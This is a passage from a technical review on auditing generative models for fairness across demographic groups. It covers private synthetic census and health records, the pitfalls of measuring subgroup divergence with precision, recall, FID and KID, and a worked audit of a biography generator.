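Fitting a separate model to each group uses almost no extra privacy budget, because each person's record goes into only one model. Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the budget to measure the group sizes, and each model can use the other 99%. But each model adds the same amount of noise to smaller counts. If a relationship is the same in all four groups, the separate models also estimate it four times, each time from less data.

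At ε = 1, separate models did not generally do worse than a shared one on pairs of attributes, although the paper states that they do worse. Separate AIM models had slightly lower divergences for all four groups. With PrivBayes, the divergence fell from 16.1 to 10.8 for Black men and from 15.0 to 10.9 for Black women, and rose only for white women, from 5.8 to 6.0. With MST, it fell for two groups and rose for the other two.

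The claim becomes true for AIM when one compares more attributes at once. The table gives AIM's average total variation at ε = 1, again multiplied by 100.

| Attributes compared at once | Black men, one model | Black men, separate model | Black women, one model | Black women, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
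| 4 | 29.6 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |

A likely reason is that each extra attribute divides a group into smaller cells, which the same noise distorts more. With PrivBayes, separate models still fitted the data for Black people better with four attributes. Whether to fit groups separately under strong privacy therefore depends on the generator and how detailed an analysis the records must support.

### A better fit can make a classifier worse

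The researchers also trained classifiers on the synthetic census records to predict whether a person had a high income, and tested them on real people's records. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with a high income above one with a low income. Classifiers trained on real records scored between 87% and 89% in every group. The table compares how much AUROC fell when classifiers were trained on MST's synthetic records instead of real ones with the divergence on pairs of attributes, both without privacy noise.

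| MST | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, one model | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| AUROC loss in points, one model | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Divergence, separate models | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| AUROC loss in points, separate models | 7.3 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |

With one model, the divergence is more than twice as high for Black people as for white people, but the classifier's loss is about 8 points for men and 10 for women, whatever their race. The loss is therefore smaller for Black men than for white women, although an auditor who looked only at divergence would expect it to be much larger.

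Separate models cut the divergence for Black men by more than half but doubled their AUROC loss. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate models can miss information the classifier needs and a shared model captures. A classifier mainly needs the attributes that help predict income, whereas the divergence measures errors in every attribute. An error in an attribute unrelated to income may not affect a classifier but may still mislead someone who reads the records to learn about a group.

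With AIM and moderate or weak privacy noise (ε = 10 or 100), separate models reduced the classifier's loss for all four groups. But with strong noise (ε = 1), separate models increased the loss for Black men and Black women under AIM, MST and PrivBayes. So for classifiers, the warning about strong privacy holds for the smaller groups.

Developers could also try to correct the classifier instead of the generator. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares ways of doing this for classifiers trained on private synthetic data from AIM.

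### Synthetic health records

Groups of patients are often too small for separate models. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes a compromise called partial pooling, in which each group's estimate combines a shared part with an adjustment for that group. The less information there is about a group, the more its estimate relies on the shared part.

*Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea. Its generator, CA-GAN, learns the distribution of all patients but produces new records only for an under-represented group. It was tested on 3,343 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 4,192 with sepsis. An earlier GAN covered little of the variety among Black patients, while CA-GAN covered more and reduced the median KL divergence per variable from 0.027 to 0.006 for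 low blood pressure and from 0.061 to 0.023 for sepsis. For sepsis, though, a much simpler method that interpolates between similar patients did equally well on this measure.

Specifying the group also lowered a language model's divergence. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write intensive-care records, either by imitating an example or by generating patients of a stated race and gender. The average KL divergence per variable ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 across five groups when the model imitated an example, and from 0.33 to 0.40 when race and gender were stated. Lin and colleagues conclude that disparity between racial groups is minimal. However, their five groups are Black, Hispanic, Asian and other patients, and women, and without figures for white patients or men, one can't tell whether the model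 fits the majority better.

Generators can make errors on large groups too. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested four generators on a simulated cohort of 50,000 Australian adults, divided by neighbourhood disadvantage into five groups of at least 8,000 people each. All four generators reproduced the overall distribution of each variable well but were less accurate within the five groups.

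They also used the synthetic records to fit a model of the risk of heart disease, then compared predicted with actual risk in the original cohort. The slope of this relationship is 1 if the predictions are right. For the best generator, the slope differed from 1 by only 0.05 overall, but by between 0.15 and 0.35 within the five groups. The error was largest for the least disadvantaged group. For a risk model fitted to the original data, the slope was off by at most 0.08 in any group, although testing the model on the same data makes it look more accurate than it is.

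Other studies of health records focus on how often each group appears. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, found that three GANs produced many combinations of age, race and gender too often or too rarely. Adding a few records for under-represented combinations before training improved the balance, but this doesn't show that the records within each combination became more accurate. The review *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (2026) cites a comparison by Warnecke and colleagues in which generators with similar overall usefulness had markedly different effects on subgroups.

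A generator that represented small groups well could help test other medical software on them. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tried this with intensive-care data for 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. They set aside 80% of each group's real patients as a reference, then estimated a classifier's AUROC on those patients in two ways, using either the remaining 20% or a large set of synthetic patients. With their best generator, the synthetic patients gave the better estimate in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the dataset and task.

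However, the test favours the synthetic patients because the generator was trained on the reference patients. A hospital with only the smaller sample would have to train its generator on it, and the synthetic patients could then reproduce that sample's chance errors.

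## Whether group divergences can be measured well enough for an audit

The gaps between groups in faces, biographies and census records are estimated from samples, so an auditor needs to know how large the errors in these estimates can be. The published results for faces and biographies allow two checks.

### Two checks on the published figures

Exact overall precision and recall are weighted averages of the group figures, so each must lie between the lowest and highest group figures. In the detailed results of Vérine and colleagues, the overall figure is usually outside this range. For example, after min–max training with matched proportions, EDM-VP has a precision of 96.8 for men and 96.7 for women, but 89.4 overall. Before any training for fairness, LLaMA 1B has a precision of 55.7 for men and 76.9 for women, but 50.5 overall.

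The table counts such cases across the 16 sets of results for faces and the 16 for biographies.

| Outputs | Measure | Overall figure below both groups | Between them | Above both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Precision | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Faces | Recall | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Biographies | Precision | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Biographies | Recall | 0 | 2 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 64 overall figures are where they should be. For faces, the others differ from the nearer group's figure by a median of 2 points and a maximum of 8.9. For biographies, the largest difference is 12.1 points.

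The second check compares each face model's scores under matched and equal proportions. The scores within each group should be the same in both, because only the mix of women and men changes.

| Model | Proportions | Precision, women | Precision, men | Recall, women | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-VP, baseline | Matched | 97.2 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| EDM-VP, baseline | Equal | 97.8 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
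| EDM-VE, baseline | Matched | 98.0 | 95.9 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| EDM-VE, baseline | Equal | 97.6 | 97.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| EDM-VE, conditional | Matched | 97.4 | 98.2 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| EDM-VE, conditional | Equal | 98.7 | 95.5 | 81.2 | 90.9 |

EDM-VP nearly passes, since none of its scores changes by more than 0.6 points. But for the baseline, EDM-VE, the precision gap falls from 2.1 points to 0.4 and the recall gap from 4.4 to 2.2, even though the model is the same. In the conditional version, the recall gap grows from 2.7 points to 9.7, and precision goes from being higher for men to being higher for women.

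Counting error is too small to explain this. If 95% of a group's images are realistic, a sample of 20,000 will typically give a figure within 0.2 percentage points of that. Most of the error probably comes from estimating which regions the real and generated images occupy.

A gap of two or three points in one measurement is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces one gender less well. A two-point narrowing is also weak evidence that a fairness method works, because measuring EDM-VE again narrowed its gap by as much. The baseline face models have higher precision for women and higher recall for men in all four settings, but a measurement error that recurs each time could also produce that pattern. The precision gaps of around 20 points in biographies and the 90-point recall gap in the deliberately damaged faces are much harder to attribute to measurement error, though the exact size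 of the biography gaps is uncertain.

### Why estimated supports break the rule

Precision and recall depend on the support of each distribution, which researchers have to estimate from a sample. The support they estimate for everyone differs from the combined supports they estimate for women and for men.

Suppose a single feature places each image on a line, with the real women at 0, 4 and 8 and the real men at 1, 5 and 9. We estimate each group's support by drawing an interval around every real image that reaches as far as its nearest neighbour in the group. Each nearest neighbour is 4 away, so the women's intervals cover −4 to 12 and the men's cover −3 to 13. A model that places its women and men at 2.5 and 6.5 has a precision of 100% for both groups.

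When we pool the two groups, each real image has a neighbour only 1 away, so the intervals shrink and leave gaps between 2 and 3 and between 6 and 7. All the generated images fall in these gaps, so overall precision is zero.

Pooling the groups can also raise a score, because a distorted picture of a man may lie close to real pictures of women. Such overlaps are more likely after Vérine and colleagues compress the embeddings, which can bring images that clearly differ in gender close together. Biographies are sorted by pronoun count, so a text with equal numbers of male and female pronouns is assigned to neither group. If the overall figures include these texts, those figures may not fall between the figures for the two groups.

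Unusual real images can also distort the measurement. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains that a real image far from all the others gets a very large ball, and poor images inside it count as realistic. A group with more varied members can therefore have higher precision even if the generator is no better at producing it. Vérine and colleagues use a method that keeps only the statistically significant parts of each region, which should reduce this problem. But pooling can change which parts are significant, because each group is only a fraction of the pooled sample.

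*PrITTI* (2025), which introduces a generator of 3D city scenes, found that precision and recall were highly sensitive to the software, the number of samples, the diversity of the real data and the number of neighbours k. Both scores rose with k. Scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if the auditors made the same choices.

*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) proves that one nearest-neighbour estimate of precision approaches the true value on average as the sample grows, provided that k, the number of neighbours, also grows, but more slowly. For a related estimator, the paper's upper bound on the error depends exponentially on the number of features, so describing each image with many features may require impractically many images.

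### FID is too high for small samples

FID has a more predictable error. Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means and covariances, and FID treats any such difference as distance. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the average estimate from N generated images is

true FID + K/N + smaller terms.

The constant K depends on the generator. Suppose the true FID is 5 and K is 6,000 for both a majority and a minority group. An auditor with 10,000 images of the majority and 1,000 of the minority will get scores of about 5.6 and 11. The minority's images will seem about twice as bad, although the model reproduces both groups equally well.

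Ibrahim and colleagues measured this effect on chest X-rays by reducing the number of images while keeping the generator and demographic group the same. FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60.

The results for faces may contain the same error. Men make up 44% of the images with matched proportions and 50% with equal proportions. In all eight versions of the two face models, men's FID is worse with matched proportions, while women's is the same or slightly better. Vérine and colleagues describe using 20,000 images of each gender, but one would expect this pattern if the FID sample sizes followed the group shares. In the baseline EDM-VP, the FID gap is 0.34 with matched proportions and 0.21 with equal ones.

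Equal sample sizes remove the bias from a comparison only if K is the same for both groups. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design and found that the GANs' ranking changed with the sample size N, so they reject comparisons at any fixed sample size. Ibrahim and colleagues found that K varied much less across demographic groups in their X-rays, typically differing from its average by about 9%. Equal samples may therefore be good enough for groups whose images are broadly similar, but an auditor should check by calculating FID at several sample sizes.

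Chong and Forsyth's own solution is to estimate the score for an unlimited number of images. In the example, the minority's FID averages 11 with 1,000 images and 8 with 2,000. Doubling the second score and subtracting the first cancels K/N and gives the true value:

2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

In practice, they calculate FID at 15 sample sizes and fit a straight line against 1/N. The fit works well with tens of thousands of images, but for small groups, the terms the formula neglects become important. When Ibrahim and colleagues extrapolated from 150 images, they recovered only 36% of the difference between the small-sample score and the score from all the group's images.

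Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, explain why so many images are necessary. They prove that the bias of the usual estimate can be as large as a constant times d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. Inception has 2,048 features, so d² is about 4.2 million. In some of their tests, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

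They also introduce better estimators. One needs a number of images proportional to d, and they prove that no method can need fewer, up to a constant factor. Another, which extends Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation, was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the original was with 50,000. These are large improvements for anyone who can easily generate images. But the theory assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the real distribution is known exactly. A small group has few real images, and generating more images can't correct the bias this causes. In the X-ray experiments, that bias was about one and a half times as large as the bias from the generated sample.

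The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) avoids the bias. It uses a function k that measures how similar two images' features are:

KID = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

The first two averages use pairs of different images from the same sample. Each average is correct in expectation at any sample size, so the total is too. KID showed no consistent drift on the same X-rays for which FID rose by 25%. According to Chong and Forsyth, KID's disadvantage is its relatively high variance. For a small group, KID will not systematically exaggerate the error, but a single estimate may be far from the true value.

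### Pooled and averaged scores

An auditor might want to combine the group scores into one. For an f-divergence, the weighted average of the group scores equals the overall divergence if the model generates the groups in the same proportions as the data and each output's group can be identified from the output itself. No such rule holds for FID, and in all 16 sets of results for faces, the overall FID is lower than both the FID for women and the FID for men.

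*On the Distributed Evaluation of Generative Models* (Wang, Farnia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice between pooling and averaging can change which model looks best. The paper considers real data held by several owners, such as phone users who don't want to share their photographs. Each owner compares the model's output with their own data and reports only the score. In one experiment, six owners gave two face generators almost the same FIDs, averaging 195.04 and 195.37. When the researchers pooled the owners' images and calculated a single FID for each generator, the scores were 100.49 and 190.93.

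For data with one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose two owners have equal amounts of data, with means of −4 and 4 and a standard deviation of 3 each. The pooled data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Generator | FID for each owner | FID on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 20 | 0 |
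| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 16 | 4 |

The first generator matches the pooled data exactly, but the second, which produces too little variety, has the better average FID across the owners. Wang and colleagues prove that no way of combining the owners' FIDs always gives the same ranking as the FID on the pooled data.

KID does not have this problem. The owners' average KID provably equals the pooled KID plus a number that depends only on the real data. Because this number is the same for every model, both scores rank models in the same order.

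The guarantee applies when every owner evaluates the model's whole output. A fairness audit instead compares generated women with real women and generated men with real men, and errors in the two groups can cancel in the pooled KID. With the simplest kernel, KID is the squared difference in means. If women and men are equally common, a model that makes a feature 1 unit too high for women and 1 unit too low for men has a pooled KID of 0 and an average group KID of 1. A second model that makes the feature half a unit too high for everyone scores 0.25 on both. The first model has the better pooled score but the worse group average, so an auditor using KID still has to measure each group.

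### Features that miss some differences

All these image scores compare features computed by a network, and those features may not capture what matters for a particular group. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan created pairs of synthetic faces that differed in roughly one attribute, such as skin tone, hair length or a hat. They varied how common each attribute was and measured the effect on the Fréchet distance in six sets of features.

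Inception features responded most to hats and very little to wrinkles, smooth skin, face shape or frowning. Blurring the eyes hardly changed the distance. A generator that removed wrinkles from elderly people's faces might therefore have a good FID for elderly people. Features from a network trained to recognise race, age and gender were much more sensitive to skin tone and hair length. Features from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, responded to everything the researchers tested. The researchers recommend CLIP over networks trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs.

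*Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* tests whether features respond equally to the same fault in different groups. The researchers generated pictures of women and men in ten professions, then degraded both sets in the same ways, for example by using fewer denoising steps. A reliable quality score should fall equally for women and men, so the researchers judged each set of features by how unequal the falls were. Scores from a network trained on faces fell less evenly than those from a network trained on general images, so specialised training does not guarantee fairness.

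The test depends on the damage being equal for women and men. The researchers checked this with four other quality-scoring networks and found no significant difference between the two groups. However, those networks might share the same bias, and people did not rate the full set of images.

### Errors in assigning the group

In the same experiments, features often placed poor pictures of women or men among those of the other gender, but mostly placed good pictures correctly. A classifier that uses such features to label images by gender may therefore put a model's worst images in the wrong group.

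Suppose a model generates 5,000 women, all realistic, and 5,000 men, of whom 10% are badly drawn. Precision is 100% for women and 90% for men. If the classifier labels half of the badly drawn men as women, the men's group contains 4,500 good images and 250 bad ones, so its precision rises to 94.7%. The women's group contains 5,000 good images and 250 bad ones, so its precision falls to 95.2%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to half a point, even though the classifier labels 97.5% of the images correctly.

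Vérine and colleagues use the same network, adjusted to recognise gender in FFHQ photographs, to label the faces and to provide their features. If the network mislabels a picture, the picture's features are also likely to be close to those of real pictures of the wrong gender, so it may even count as realistic. For biographies, they describe the pronoun count as perfect in the main text, but in the appendix they call it noisy, though good enough for short summaries.

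Label errors distort measurements most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 10,000 outputs, and a classifier is correct for 99% of outputs both inside and outside the group. It labels 99 of the 100 members correctly but also assigns 99 of the 9,900 other outputs to the group, so half of the outputs it puts in the group don't belong there. If the real examples are labeled correctly, the measured total variation for this group will be about 0.5 even when the model reproduces its members perfectly.

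Using the same classifier on the real examples removes this error for a perfect model, because both samples then contain the same mix of misclassified examples from other groups. For an imperfect model, these misclassified examples can still hide some of the difference between the real and generated samples. The best remedy for a small group is to have people check every generated example that the classifier assigns to it.

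### Why an overall score is no substitute

There are many ways to mismeasure a group's divergence, so a developer may prefer to reduce the overall divergence until no group could have a large one. A group's divergence can be as high as the overall divergence divided by the group's share, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 for a group with a 1% share requires an overall divergence of at most 0.001.

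Even if a model met this limit, it would be difficult to confirm. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of output. Even for a perfect model, the KL divergence between the target distribution and the frequencies in n outputs averages about 999/(2n ln 2) bits, because some kinds appear slightly too often by chance. With a million outputs, this is 0.0007 bits, most of the permitted 0.001.

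Measuring the group directly is much easier. If ten of the thousand kinds belong to the group, about 10,000 of the million outputs do too. Comparing only these with the group's real distribution gives a chance error of about 0.0006 bits, far below the limit, which is now 0.1. The auditor also learns which group has the problem. The overall approach can't be used with FID, because the limit holds only for f-divergences.

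### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to test a biography generator against 100,000 real biographies, of which 25,000 are about women, 74,800 about men and 200 about non-binary people. The auditor sorts the biographies into twenty equally common occupations and compares their frequencies using total variation.

An auditor should choose the groups and the measure before looking at any results. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* warns that small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance". Suppose an auditor runs independent tests on 40 groups, each with a 5% chance of flagging a group by mistake. A perfect model would then have an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. An auditor who finds an unexpected problem while exploring the data should test it again on examples not used in the search.

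If 0.2% of 100,000 generated biographies are about non-binary people, chance will rarely move that group's share outside the range from 0.17% to 0.23%. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the labels in every group.

The auditor then draws equally large samples of real and generated biographies for each group. Ideally, the generated biographies come from the model's ordinary output. Asking explicitly for biographies of women would be quicker, but it would test how the model responds to a different prompt.

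To interpret the scores, the auditor needs a floor, the score a perfect model would get, which can be measured by comparing two separate samples of real biographies. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of generated tissue images, likewise matches the sample sizes of each comparison and its reference. The table gives the average measured value for three models. Two of them make half of the occupations too common and the other half too rare by equal amounts.

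| Biographies in each sample | Perfect model | True total variation 0.05 | True total variation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

There are enough real biographies of women and men for two separate samples of 10,000, but only enough of non-binary people for two samples of 100. Suppose that these are the results:

| Group | Real compared with real | Model compared with real | 95% interval |
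|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| Men | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Non-binary people | 0.24 | 0.27 | Too few to judge |

Non-binary people have the highest score, but the floor shows that this is mostly due to the small sample. With 100 biographies, the score typically varies by about 0.04 between samples, so their score of 0.27 could come from a perfect model or from one as inaccurate as the model is for women. Women have the worst result among the groups the auditor can judge. The gap between women and men is 0.10, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.12.

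The auditor should publish each group's value as well as the gap. The uncertainty intervals should account for the sampling of both real and generated examples. For scores based on nearest neighbours, the usual resampling with replacement is unsuitable because it creates copies of the same image at distance zero. Drawing several smaller samples without replacement avoids this.

With many groups, the worst result will look worse than it is. Suppose a model has the same precision in twenty groups and each estimate has a standard error of one point. The lowest estimate will be about 1.9 points too low on average, and the gap between the lowest and highest will average 3.7 points. Measuring the apparent worst group again with a new sample corrects this, if there are enough real examples.

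For groups too small to measure well, the auditor should state how large an error the audit could have missed. With 100 biographies, a total variation of about 0.25 would have only an even chance of being distinguishable from the floor. Readers learn much more from that figure than from a pass, and it gives the developer a reason to collect more real biographies of non-binary people.
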